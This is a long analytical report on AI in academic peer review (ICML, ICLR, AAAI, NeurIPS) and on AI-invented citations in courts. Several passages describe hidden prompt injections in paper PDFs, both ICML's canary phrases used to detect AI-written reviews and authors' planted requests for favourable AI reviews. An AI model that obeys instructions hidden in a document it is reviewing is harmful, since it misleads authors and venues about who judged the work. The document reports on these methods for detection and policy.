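ICML's organisers surveyed past reviewers before settling on a rule. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025) report in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* that about 40 percent of respondents to the second survey strongly preferred to review under a complete ban, and about 30 percent strongly preferred limited use. About half wanted their own papers reviewed without AI. Only 74 of the 500 people contacted replied, so even if they were a representative sample, the 40 percent could be off by 11 points either way. Even so, any single rule would clearly displease many people. About 40 percent also said that losing AI help with their writing would hamper them and might make them stop reviewing.

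ICML therefore offered both rules. Policy A banned AI, apart from inadvertent use through tools such as search engines and spelling checkers. Policy B let reviewers use a model to explain concepts, find related work and polish their finished text. They could not ask it to summarise the paper, list its strengths and weaknesses or suggest questions for the authors. Any model they used had to limit how long it kept their data and not train on it, although the organisers conceded that they couldn't enforce this.

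Authors stated whether their paper required Policy A, and reviewers stated which policy they preferred. ICML then assigned each reviewer one policy for all the papers they reviewed. Reviewers whose own papers required Policy A had to be willing to review under it too.

ICML showed the AI policy chosen for a paper only to its authors, and a reviewer's policy only to that reviewer. Mao (2026), in *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience*, found this confusing because an area chair who read a suspicious review couldn't tell whether the reviewer had broken a rule.

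### Two phrases out of 170,000

ICML's organisers also prepared a test, for which they drew up a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and picked two at random for each paper. In the paper's PDF, they hid an instruction for language models to include both phrases in any review. If a reviewer uploaded the PDF to a model and pasted its answer into the review form, the review would usually contain the phrases. Shortly before the submission deadline, most models the organisers tested followed the instruction more than 80 percent of the time.

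Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, report that the test caught 795 reviews, about 1 percent of all reviews, by 506 reviewers under Policy A. A person checked each one, mainly to make sure the reviewer wasn't just pointing out the hidden instruction. ICML deleted the 795 reviews. It also removed 51 reviewers from the pool, along with all their reviews, because the test had caught more than half of their reviews. It then rejected 497 papers, about 2 percent of submissions, because the author named as reciprocal reviewer had broken the ban.

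The organisers' post first linked those 497 papers to 506 reciprocal reviewers, but on 26 March 2026 they corrected the number to 398. The other 108 people they caught were not reciprocal reviewers for any active submission, so they lost reviews but no papers.

The rejections came just before authors and reviewers were due to begin discussion on 24 March. Some area chairs had to find replacement reviewers, and the organisers warned that people whose papers they had rejected might stop responding. One of the 16 papers Mao oversaw was among those rejected.

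### Why a false match is so unlikely

Rao and colleagues, whose method ICML adapted, have the organisers choose the telltale words at random. This avoids a detector's mistakes about style, because the risk of a false match doesn't depend on how people write or how their style changes.

The chance that ICML would pick any particular pair of phrases was less than one in ten billion. This is not quite the chance of wrongly catching someone, because an ordinary review may already contain several phrases from the dictionary. If it contains *k* of them, the chance that both chosen phrases are among them is about

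(*k* / 170,000)²

For a review with ten such phrases, the chance of a false match is about one in 290 million. Across 40,000 reviews, the chance of at least one false match would be about one in 7,000. ICML's own figure for all the reviews its Policy A reviewers submitted is one in 10,000.

Together, the phrases and the manual check are strong evidence that the review contains text from a model that had read the PDF. They do not show who wrote the rest of the review or chose the score. A reviewer might have read the paper closely, formed an opinion and then asked a chatbot to word it. Policy A banned this too, so the organisers did not need to establish whether it had happened. They said they were not judging the reviews' quality or the reviewers' intentions.

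### Why 795 is a minimum

The test catches only careless copying. Some models did not follow the instruction, and a reviewer who rewrote the chatbot's answer could remove the phrases without noticing. The test was also publicly known for almost the whole reviewing period, so anyone who wanted to evade it had time to do so.

None of the 795 reviews was written under Policy B, although ICML had marked every PDF. Reviewers under Policy B were allowed to give the paper to a model, so finding the phrases in their reviews would not prove a breach. The 1 percent is a share of all reviews, so the share among those written under Policy A must be higher.

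Most of the reviewers who were caught either had not used AI for every review or had hidden it better in some than in others. The 506 reviewers averaged 1.6 flagged reviews each, of the five or six they were assigned. If the test caught 80 percent of reviews pasted from AI, someone who pasted five would be flagged at least three times in about 94 percent of cases. Only 51 people were flagged in more than half of their reviews. Reviewers who turned to AI when they ran out of time before the deadline would produce this pattern, but so would reviewers who rewrote some of the AI's answers.

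ICML's count doesn't contradict the 21 percent that Emi reported for ICLR, because the two conferences had different rules and a test for pasted text finds much less AI use than a detector does.

### Was it fair to reject the papers?

The penalty was easier to defend because reviewers had agreed to the rules. Nobody who strongly preferred Policy B had to follow Policy A. According to ICML, reviewers could see their assigned policy whenever they logged in, and the review form made them affirm that they had followed it and that a breach could lead to rejection of their own papers. The organisers therefore only had to show that a reviewer had agreed to a rule and broken it, without settling whether AI reviews are any good.

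Reviewers who had said they would accept either policy gave weaker consent, since ICML chose Policy A for them. But they knew which policy applied before they wrote anything.

Co-authors had agreed to much less. If the 497 papers had five authors each, the penalty fell on up to 2,000 people who had not broken the rule. A student may have lost their only submission because a colleague broke it. The computer scientist Ben Recht writes in *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man* (Theory of Computing Report, 2026) that ICML accepts 20 to 25 percent of papers. At that rate, about 100 to 125 of the 497 would have been accepted.

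ACL Rolling Review answers that reviewing is part of writing papers, and that people who sign a submission also accept the duties that come with it. ICML's rules had warned that negligence could get a reviewer's papers rejected, and its penalty was narrower than those rules allowed. The organisers rejected only papers for which the offender was the designated reviewer, and nobody could be the designated reviewer for more than two. Recht writes, incorrectly, that ICML rejected every paper the offenders had written.

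The comparison with fabricated references is awkward for ICML, though, because co-authors can check a reference list before submission but can't check a colleague's reviews. ICML forbids reviewers to share the papers they are reviewing without permission, so co-authors could only choose a reliable colleague and send a reminder.

EMNLP, which also rejects irresponsible reviewers' papers, considered a way to let such papers go ahead but found that it would break authorship rules. Removing the offender's name, for example, would misstate who had done the research. Banning the reviewer from the next conference would be fairer to co-authors, who would know about the ban before they planned their submissions, but it would be a weaker threat to anyone who wasn't planning to submit again.

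The unequal treatment of offenders is harder to justify. The 108 people who were not reviewing on behalf of an active submission broke the same rule but kept any papers they had, so the severity of the penalty depended on a form that a group had filled in weeks earlier. A ban could have applied to all 506 offenders.

Recht objects to the whole exercise because he thinks the process was already meaningless at this scale, that each new rule makes reviewing more mechanical and so better suited to machines, and that people will check PDFs for hidden text next year. He is probably right about the last point. The organisers said the test was easy to circumvent, so a fall in the number caught in 2027 would not show that reviewers had become more honest. But the test led to the removal of 795 reviews that broke a promise to authors, which was worth something even if it works only once.

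Liu, who reviewed under Policy B, would punish bad reviewing whether or not AI was involved. AI helped Liu notice unfair comparisons between methods that a tired reviewer would skim past, but a careless reviewer can use it to produce more bad criticism faster. Liu proposes that area chairs give bad reviews less weight and drop reviewers who keep writing them. This deals with the harm directly, but area chairs would have to judge the quality of thousands of reviews, while ICML's test needed only a match and a quick look.

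### Authors who tried to sway AI reviewers

Some authors also hid instructions in their papers, asking any language model that read the file to give the paper a favourable review. This is a form of prompt injection, which means planting text that a model will treat as an order. It works only if the reviewer has a model do the review.

If a request hidden in a paper led to a favourable AI-written review, ICLR treated this as collusion between author and reviewer, even if they had never been in contact. Failed attempts also broke its code of ethics. ICML used software to look for hidden text, and it may reject all of an author's papers if one contains a hidden request, even if some of its authors didn't know about it. NeurIPS asks reviewers to report any hidden requests they find. Reiter (2026), in *desk rejection is an unfortunate necessity*, also favours rejecting such papers without review.

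ICML used the same technique against reviewers, but its instruction called for two harmless phrases and did not influence the verdict, whereas the authors' instructions were meant to secure a favorable one.

In February 2026 ICML added that it would not penalise authors whose hidden text only tried to detect AI reviewers. This is reasonable, but authors' traps are weaker evidence than the organisers' own. The author chooses the words, so nobody can calculate the chance that they appear in a review by coincidence, and an author with a bad review has a motive to see a match. The author also can't see which policy the reviewer was under, so the reviewer may have been allowed to use AI.

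## Does AI help supplied by the venue make review better?

While some conferences were penalising reviewers who secretly handed their work to chatbots, others were building AI into review. A venue that supplies the AI can choose the model, control where confidential papers go and label the output, so nobody is misled about who wrote what. Venues have used AI to screen submissions, coach human reviewers and write extra reviews. The best evidence shows that it can make reviews more specific and catch technical errors, but not yet that venues make better decisions as a result.

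### Screening submissions

Large publishers, including Springer Nature, Elsevier and Wiley, are testing AI for checks before peer review. Image software compares a manuscript's figures with one another and with published ones to find pictures reused as the results of different experiments. Paper-mill software looks for traits that fraudulent papers share, such as stock phrasing or suspicious email addresses. Scope tools compare a manuscript's topic with what the journal usually publishes.

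An editor can check a suspected duplicate image by comparing the two pictures, then ask the authors for the originals. Resemblance to paper-mill articles is much weaker evidence, because honest authors also use stock phrases. A tool that checks whether a paper fits the journal's scope is most likely to be wrong about unusual work that crosses fields, so an editor should at least read the abstract before rejecting a paper based on the tool's result.

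Suppose that 30 of 1,000 manuscripts contain a duplicated image, and that the software catches 27 of them but wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 970. An editor then has to examine about 76 papers instead of 1,000, and roughly a third of the flags are right. This greatly reduces the editor's work, but it would be a serious injustice if the journal rejected every flagged paper automatically. A vendor could truthfully advertise that its software catches 90 percent of duplicates without mentioning the 49 or so wrong flags. Independent tests can reveal such errors. Badalova and Mayr's tests found that reference checkers wrongly flagged more than a quarter of sound references.

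Software that tries to judge quality is riskier. *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier system that predicted acceptance from a paper's readability and formatting. A chatbot can now supply both, so a journal that sorted papers this way would favour authors who used one.

Authors can also run checks before they submit. In January 2026 ICML let authors use Google's Paper Assistant Tool, which commented on about 4,500 papers, usually within half an hour. Only the authors saw the comments. NeurIPS later offered the same tool, also outside its review process. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) reports survey results from the pilots at ICML and STOC, a theoretical computer science conference. About 92 percent of participants found the feedback helpful, and 35 percent of theory authors found gaps that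 took more than an hour to fix. Participants chose to use the tool, so they may have been more favourable than other authors, but reviewers did not have to find any gaps that were fixed before submission.

### Coaching reviewers at ICLR

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of a system that commented on reviews for ICLR 2025. The system looked for vague criticism, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. About an hour after someone submitted a review, it posted suggestions that only the reviewer and the program chairs could see. The reviewer could ignore them.

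Before reviewing began, the researchers randomly split the papers into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews would be eligible for feedback. This made 22,467 reviews eligible and left 22,364 as a control group. The system rated 2,692 of the eligible reviews good enough already, and its suggestions for another 829 failed automated quality tests. Reviewers received suggestions on the remaining 18,946.

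Reviewers who received AI feedback revised their reviews in 26.6 percent of cases, compared with 9.4 percent in the control group. This 17-point gap slightly overstates the effect because the control group included reviews that needed no feedback. Measured against all eligible reviews, the revision rate was at least 22.4 percent, so the effect was 13 points or a little more. The feedback therefore led to roughly 3,000 additional revisions. At about 50 cents per review, each additional revision cost just under four dollars.

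| Outcome | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Average words added to a review | 7 | 21 |
| Average length of authors' reply | 807 words | 855 words |
| Average length of reviewer's answer | 110 words | 116 words |
| Reviewers who changed a score during discussion | 30.6% | 31.7% |
| Papers accepted | 30.8% | 32.3% |

Longer reviews are not necessarily better, so two AI researchers compared the original and revised versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which. They preferred the revision in 89 cases. However, the sample came from reviewers who had followed most of the suggestions, so the result shows how much the feedback could help when reviewers used it. Reviewers adopted only about 18 percent of all the suggestions.

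The published examples show quite different kinds of revision. One reviewer had criticised a mathematical assumption in a paper and, after the system asked for detail, cited earlier work that managed without it. Another had complained that a paper tested only one kind of visual task. The system offered two sample questions for the authors, and the reviewer pasted them in word for word. Both reviews became more specific, but in the second case the authors had to answer questions that a model had generated.

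The difference in acceptance rates was small enough to be due to chance, and the true effect could plausibly be anything from zero to a rise of about three percentage points. Even a precise figure would not show whether decisions improved, because a conference that replaced 100 weak papers with 100 good ones would have the same acceptance rate. To find out, ICLR would have needed something like the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, in which a second committee judged the same papers.

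Chen and colleagues surveyed 51 reviewers who had received the feedback. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated its relevance 4.5 and their willingness to use such a tool again about the same. They were neutral on whether it was constructive. More than half had revised their reviews, twice the conference-wide rate, so they were probably keener than most reviewers. More experienced reviewers were less likely to revise, perhaps because they had less to fix or more confidence in their first opinion. If such feedback mostly helps beginners, it suits conferences that have had to recruit many of them.

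Other venues have given AI a narrower task. ACL Rolling Review's *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* describes software that checks reviews for 10 of the 17 bad habits listed in the venue's reviewer guidelines, such as dismissing a method as too simple or a topic as too niche. After a promising test on 700 comments, the editors began a larger trial in May 2026. Reviewers can easily check the software's advice against the written guidelines.

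### An AI review for every paper at AAAI

For its 2026 conference, AAAI had AI assess the papers themselves, adding one clearly labelled AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*). The AI review appeared beside at least two human reviews, gave no score or recommendation, and did not replace any human reviewer.

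Earlier research had shown that simply asking a chatbot for a review gives poor results. The AAAI system therefore took a language model through five rounds, covering the paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. The model could run code to test calculations and search the web for earlier work. It then drafted a review, checked the draft for unsupported claims and revised it. The organisers inspected the output for the first 30 percent of papers before processing the rest.

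The whole run took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper, which OpenAI covered with donated credits. One more human review of every paper would have taken about 115,000 hours.

The organisers then invited authors, reviewers and chairs to rate both kinds of review on a five-point scale. They received 5,834 responses, of which 2,009 concerned AI reviews. AI reviews did better on six of nine criteria, including the first five in this table.

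| Criterion | Points by which AI reviews did better or worse |
|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | 0.67 better |
| Raising points nobody had considered | 0.61 better |
| Suggesting improvements to presentation | 0.54 better |
| Suggesting improvements to research design | 0.49 better |
| Thoroughness | 0.48 better |
| Avoiding wrong or unhelpful suggestions | 0.11 worse |
| Avoiding technical errors of its own | 0.22 worse |
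| Keeping minor issues in proportion | 0.38 worse |

These ratings have several weaknesses. Everyone knew which review came from AI. People chose whether to answer, and many more authors rated human reviews (2,500) than AI reviews (575), so the two sets of ratings came partly from different people. Authors were also more enthusiastic than reviewers and chairs.

Reviewers and chairs gave more mixed answers when asked about the AI reviews alone. About 47 percent agreed that the AI had found problems a human would have struggled to catch, and 49 percent agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 14 percent said it had changed their view of the paper. In written comments, people complained most often that the AI judged novelty and importance poorly. They also described nitpicking, excessive length, misread equations and tables, and a shallow grasp of the field.

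Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on planted errors. They used a language model to insert 783 faults into copies of papers from the previous year's conference. The system caught 64 percent of them, against 43 percent for a model given a single prompt. It did best on correctness (76 percent) and worst on significance (45 percent). The test did not penalise false alarms, so a system that criticised everything would score well. A language model also decided whether each review had found the fault.

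The pilot cannot show whether AI reviews improved AAAI's decisions, because every paper got one. Senior committee members could read the AI reviews when choosing which papers to reject after the first phase, and authors could reply only if their paper passed that phase. If the AI misread a table and nobody noticed, the misreading could have contributed to a rejection before the authors could correct it. AAAI is keeping the arrangement for 2027, with two reviews in the first phase plus an AI review that has no formal role in the decision. It could learn much more by omitting the AI review from a random tenth of papers.

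### The experiment at NeurIPS

For its 2026 conference, NeurIPS designed an experiment that lets reviewers use a language model while they work. It randomly assigns each paper on a participating reviewer's list to one of three conditions: no AI help, a language model inside OpenReview with little guidance, or the model with more structured guidance on how to use it. Area chairs assess the reviews without knowing the condition. Reviewers and authors have to consent, and the organisers log every exchange with the model under random codes instead of names.

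Because one person can review different papers under different conditions, the organisers can compare each reviewer's work across conditions. This prevents one condition from looking better just because its reviewers were more diligent. The organisers should also be able to tell from the logs whether reviewers asked the model to explain a proof or simply to judge the paper.

The experiment has two likely weak points. Reviewers in the first condition might secretly use a chatbot, which would make the venue's AI look less useful than it is. Area chairs might also reward polish, because they can tell whether a review is clear and detailed but may not notice that it is wrong unless they read the paper closely. NeurIPS does not appear to have published results yet.

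### Can AI judge which research matters?

The AAAI results suggest that AI is much better at judging whether the evidence supports a paper's claims than at judging whether its findings matter. Chen and colleagues cite a similar result for an older model, GPT-4, which was more useful for finding errors and verifying checklists than for assessing a whole paper.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) directly tests whether models can tell which research is worth doing. A language model wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and for which the researchers were confident. For each pair, a model must pick the proposal the researchers preferred.

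The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers on 60 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would match on 77 percent. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so even the best one may have done little better than guessing. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap, because Fable 5 reached 69 percent on the 74 pairs whose proposals responded to different research questions.

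The 77 percent applies only to clear cases. Before the discussions and the filtering, the researchers agreed an estimated 53 percent of the time, so reviewers' opinions about the importance of an ordinary paper are an unreliable standard for judging AI too. The test also uses proposals, which contain no results to check, so it is weak evidence of how well AI can assess a finished paper.

In other tests, AI was better at planning research than at choosing what to study. In *TasteVal* (2026), the best model beat human experts at designing experiments. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

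A third test, *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), points the other way. It had models propose research based on the literature up to 2025, then compared the proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models did well on broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. This method counts a good approach as a failure if nobody published it, so it measures how closely models resemble human researchers more than how good their ideas are.

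On this evidence, venues have reason to use AI to look for faults in an analysis, because an author or reviewer can check each fault it reports. They have much less reason to trust it with desk rejections for lack of novelty or importance, even though many journals reject most of their papers at this stage and would save the most time by using AI there.

### Uniform opinions, manipulation and dependence

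A human reviewer with a strange prejudice affects perhaps five papers. A flaw in AAAI's system could affect all 22,977. Several reviews of one paper are useful because different people make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. If there are *n* reviews and the correlation between any two reviewers' errors is *r*, then averaging their scores reduces the error only as much as this number of independent reviews would:

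*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

If three reviewers rely on the same model and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they count as only one and a half independent reviewers. Adding one AI review to two independent human reviews does little harm of this kind, but the danger grows if the human reviewers read the AI's opinion before they form their own.

Some errors that models share are also unfair. *Justice in Judgment* (Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) changed the author details shown to a model and found that its reviews favoured people from highly ranked institutions. Human reviewers can have the same bias, and conferences can hide authors' names from both. But a model that can search the web, as AAAI's could, might find the paper's preprint with the names on it.

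Authors can also learn to please a known AI reviewer. A review costs under a dollar, so an author could put a draft through a similar system 20 times for less than 20 dollars. This helps if each round fixes a real mistake, as ICML's tool for authors was meant to do, but the author may only be finding the wording that draws the least criticism. Some AAAI respondents feared that authors would write for the AI at the expense of the science. AAAI limited the reward for doing so by withholding scores, and conferences already punish the cruder tactic of hiding instructions to the AI in a paper.

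Respondents also feared that reviewers would gradually lose their skills. The 51 reviewers whom Chen and colleagues surveyed did not report feeling less responsible for their reviews, but they had used a tool only once, so the survey couldn't detect a decline that might take years. A reviewer who always starts from an AI's list of faults gets less practice at finding them, and may become worse at noticing when the list is wrong.

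The gain in capacity is also smaller than the cost per review suggests. AAAI's pilot gave committee members another document to read without taking any work away. If three people spent ten minutes on each AI review, that would add about 11,500 hours. A venue saves a lot of time only if it replaces a human review with an AI one, and it would then depend on the AI to judge novelty and importance, which AAAI's participants found to be its weakest area. A safer way to save time would be to have one reviewer check the AI's list of possible technical errors while the others concentrated on whether the work is worth publishing.

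## Which lessons apply to courts?

Courts and conferences receive documents written with the same chatbots, but courts owe more to the people who submit them. Whether a conference's remedy will work for a court depends on whether the institution may refuse to look at a submission, whether it must give reasons for its decision, whether the submitter has something to lose, and whether somebody can easily check the error.

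| Question | A conference such as ICLR | A court |
|---|---|---|
| May it refuse to look? | Yes, it can desk-reject under its own rules | Rarely, since it has to consider a case even to dismiss it |
| Must it give reasons? | Only as far as it chooses | Generally yes, and the loser can usually appeal |
| Does the submitter have something to lose? | A paper, and perhaps a reputation | A lawyer can lose money and a licence, while a person without a lawyer can lose the case |
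| Can somebody check the error cheaply? | Yes for a fabricated reference, no for weak research | Yes for an invented case, no for a real case that the filing misdescribes |

NeurIPS rejected 178 position papers largely on a detector's score and ordinarily heard no appeals. A higher court would almost certainly reverse a judge who dismissed 178 lawsuits that way. Courts also can't suspend new filings the way the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* suspended submissions in February 2023, when AI-written stories swamped it. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) contrasts the magazine with US federal courts, which cannot decline cases wholesale and get more judges only if Congress creates the posts.

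### How many filings cite invented cases?

Judges decide cases partly by following earlier decisions, so a lawyer who cites an invented case is citing invented law. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps the main list of such incidents, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It counts decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material made up by AI, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. The list stood at 2,334 on 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

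*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most of these decisions involve people representing themselves. By the software vendor Vaquill AI's count, about two-thirds came from the United States in October, partly because American court records are easier to search. The barrister Matthew Lee's separate British tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases that month, according to his *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026).

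The list leaves out fakes that nobody noticed or that a judge ignored. Even so, Charlotin told Robert that there aren't that many cases, all things considered. He logged 376 worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, while people without lawyers were filing more than 10,000 federal lawsuits a quarter in the United States alone.

### More people are suing without a lawyer

Shah and Levy studied more than 4.5 million federal civil cases not brought by prisoners. For almost two decades, about 11 percent involved someone without a lawyer. That share reached 16.8 percent in fiscal 2025, and the number of such cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490. Nearly all of the increase came from plaintiffs. By May 2026 another 29,323 had been filed, according to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026). If that count began with the fiscal year in October, the same pace would produce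 44,000 to 50,000 for the full year.

Each case also makes more work for the court. Cases without a lawyer on at least one side now generate about 23 docket entries (motions, responses, orders and so on) in their first 180 days, up from 17. Because there are also more of these cases, they produce 158 percent more entries per court. The other side faces higher legal costs too. *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) cites a law firm's count in which employment suits by people without lawyers rose 49 percent in a year.

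It is less certain how much of this growth is due to AI. Shah and Levy ran a detector on 1,600 complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. It flagged one of 800 from before ChatGPT, 1 percent of those from 2023 and 18 percent of those from early 2026. If 18 percent of the 41,490 cases in fiscal 2025 had begun with an AI-written complaint, that would be about 7,500, or two-fifths of the 18,280 cases added since before ChatGPT. AI may also have prompted some of the others, because a chatbot can tell people that they have a claim without writing the complaint. The growth is concentrated in civil rights and consumer credit cases, where a chatbot helps most, and almost absent from patent cases. But Shah and Levy do not claim to have shown that AI caused the growth, and Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* contends that they attribute too much of it to AI. It also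 objects to calling people a burden on the courts for using the only kind of help they can afford.

Polished writing is no longer a sign of a strong complaint, just as it is no longer a sign of a strong paper. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) used word patterns to identify complaints that AI had probably helped to write. These cited more law than other complaints by people without lawyers, with a median of 6.0 citations per 1,000 words against 4.4. Yet courts dismissed 61.1 percent of the flagged cases that had ended, compared with 53.6 percent of the others, and the plaintiffs won no more often. Still, polish isn't a good reason to refuse a complaint. Nearly two in five of the flagged cases that had ended were not dismissed, and a court that refused everything that sounded like a chatbot would have turned those away too.

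### From two invented cases to a fine

An Oregon court had to deal with a fault that ICLR handles with a desk rejection. Charles Ringo, who had no lawyer, was appealing against a design studio. The studio's lawyer filed a brief that cited two invented cases and attributed a false statement of law to a real one.

A clerk could establish in minutes, with a few searches, that a case is invented. When another Oregon filing cited a suspicious case in October 2025, the federal judge Michael Simon found nothing at the database number given, no case anywhere between the two parties, and a different lawsuit under the docket number. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Apparent AI Hallucinations in Filing from Two >500-Lawyer Firms* (2025) reproduces his reasoning.

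In *Ringo v. Colquhoun Design Studio, LLC* (2025), the Oregon Court of Appeals struck out a lawyer's brief and issued a show-cause order, which gives a party a chance to explain why the court should not impose a penalty. The lawyer apologised but did not clearly explain what had happened. The court then set a tariff under which an invented citation costs $500, while a made-up quotation or a false account of the law costs twice as much, so the lawyer owed $2,000.

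| Step | Oregon Court of Appeals | ICLR 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the fault | The court acted without a request from the other side | Software searched for every reference, and people checked the flags |
| Hearing the accused | Before the penalty | On appeal, after the rejection |
| The document | Struck out, with 28 days to file a new one | Rejected, with other conferences open to it |
| Who pays | The lawyer | Every co-author |
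| Explanation | A published opinion, with the lawyer's apology attached | No published number of rejections for this fault |

The court didn't hold the lawyer's fault against the client, so the studio could still answer the appeal. An ICLR paper with fabricated references, by contrast, is rejected however good the research. Courts do sometimes penalize the client, but they need a reason. In another Oregon case, *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, the judge ended the lawsuit because the evidence suggested that a client had helped to produce the fakes.

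This care takes a lot of time. ICLR had around 1,000 papers with flagged citations. If an order, a reply and a written opinion took ten hours in total for each paper, the whole set would have taken 10,000 hours, or more than five people's working year. The Oregon court's routine could not handle that volume. Its judges complained that every hour spent on false citations is an hour taken from somebody else's case.

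### Have sanctions reduced the number?

The first famous court sanction, or penalty for misconduct in a case, over citations invented by AI came in June 2023, when a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm 5,000 dollars in *Mata v. Avianca*. When asked about the invented cases, the lawyers had at first stood by them and filed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also made up.

Amounts have since grown, and they depend heavily on how the lawyer behaves once caught. In *Couvrette*, the briefs contained 15 invented cases and eight false quotations. According to NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026), the judge fined the lead lawyer 15,500 dollars under the Ringo tariff, awarded the other side its legal fees and remarked on a "total lack of remorse". The fines and fees came to 110,000 dollars, the ABA Journal reports. According to the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), another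 lawyer owed 16,500 dollars under the same tariff for almost the same number of fakes, but the state court capped the amount at 10,000. The firm that had cited the case Judge Simon couldn't find admitted its mistake promptly, put things right and paid no sanction.

The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ordered two lawyers to pay $15,000 each, plus more than $30,000 in fees, according to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*. In November 2026, Ohio's Supreme Court indefinitely suspended a lawyer who had been dishonest about four invented cases and had committed other violations (Court News Ohio, *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations*, 2026).

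As with arXiv's suspensions, deterrence depends on the odds of being caught as well as the size of the penalty. If checking a brief takes an hour worth 300 dollars and the fine is 2,000 dollars, checking saves money on average only when an unchecked brief has more than a 15 percent chance of leading to a fine. If the penalty is 110,000 dollars, a chance of about one in 370 is enough. Most lawyers presumably also fear for their reputation, but some still reoffend. According to Bloomberg Government's *New Jersey Lawyer Fined $5,000 for Second Misuse of AI* (2026), a New Jersey lawyer was fined 5,000 dollars in April 2026 for a second offence, after asking for a "modest deterrent penalty" of 950 dollars.

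People without lawyers have no licence to lose, and many could not pay a large fine, but they can still lose the case. In its *Witkins v. McGreevy* order, Oregon's Supreme Court dismissed a proceeding after it asked for an explanation of some non-existent cases and received, less than 12 hours later, a declaration citing at least four more. In a separate matter, it fined the filer 500 dollars and allowed them to try again, according to OPB's *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations* (2026).

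Incidents seem to be falling. Charlotin's list has 462 decisions from the first quarter of 2026, 435 from the second, 376 from the third and 117 from the fourth up to late November, a pace of about 200 for the quarter. The recent figures will rise somewhat as Charlotin finds older decisions, but it would take many more late finds to erase the drop. The list grew by 150 between 10 October and 23 November, so at least 33 of the additions must have been decisions from earlier quarters.

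Charlotin mostly credits better AI models. That fits the timing, since the numbers kept climbing for more than two years after sanctions began in 2023. The evidence on models is mixed, however. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, gave eight generations of free ChatGPT models about 100 legal drafting tasks. GPT-5.1 invented or garbled 6.57 percent of its citations, significantly more than some earlier models had. But the decisions of late 2026 reflect filings made with newer models. Charlotin's data could help separate the two explanations. Better models would help both lawyers and people without lawyers, but if sanctions were working, incidents should have fallen faster among lawyers, who have more to lose and read about the penalties.

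Errors may also be changing form. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who removed fabricated quotation marks from a brief but left the false account of the law in place. Checking whether a case exists would not catch that error.

### Certificates and the signature

Some judges responded to *Mata* by requiring lawyers to file a statement about their use of AI. Brantley Starr, a federal judge in northern Texas, issued one of the earliest such orders in 2023, according to the National Law Review. Lawyers had to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked what it wrote. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, proposed a similar certificate that November. It dropped the idea in June 2024, reminding lawyers that they were already responsible for the accuracy of their filings. The Illinois Supreme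 Court's policy, which took effect in January 2025, does not require lawyers to disclose AI use in their pleadings.

The courts that declined to adopt rules about AI use had a good argument. Under Oregon's rules, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports its positions. Signing a brief that rests on invented cases is therefore a false certification, whether a chatbot or a person invented them. The lawyer in *Ringo* never directly acknowledged using AI, and the judges didn't need the admission. A violation of a rule about AI use would have been harder to prove. Such a rule would also depend on lawyers' honesty, and journals have found that most authors who use AI don't declare it.

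A certificate about the citations themselves is more useful. In 2026 Florida's Supreme Court changed its rules so that filers must verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Lawyers already had this duty, but people suing without a lawyer may not know about it. Liu and colleagues found no mention of AI or invented cases in New Jersey's December 2024 guide for such people. By contrast, the Oregon Court of Appeals' *Notice Regarding Court Imposition of Sanctions for Submission of Fabricated Authority* tells anyone who uses AI to check that each case exists, contains the words quoted, and reasonably supports the point made. It also lists the penalties and the cases in which the court has imposed them, including one against a person without a lawyer.

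Courts can reserve stricter certification requirements for offenders. In *Ringo*, the studio's lawyer could file a new brief only with a certificate that generative AI had not drafted it and that counsel had read every case cited.

### Checking citations when they arrive

Courts mostly discover invented cases after a judge or an opponent has begun to rely on the filing. Checking the cited cases at filing would most help people like Ringo, who had no lawyer to look them up for him.

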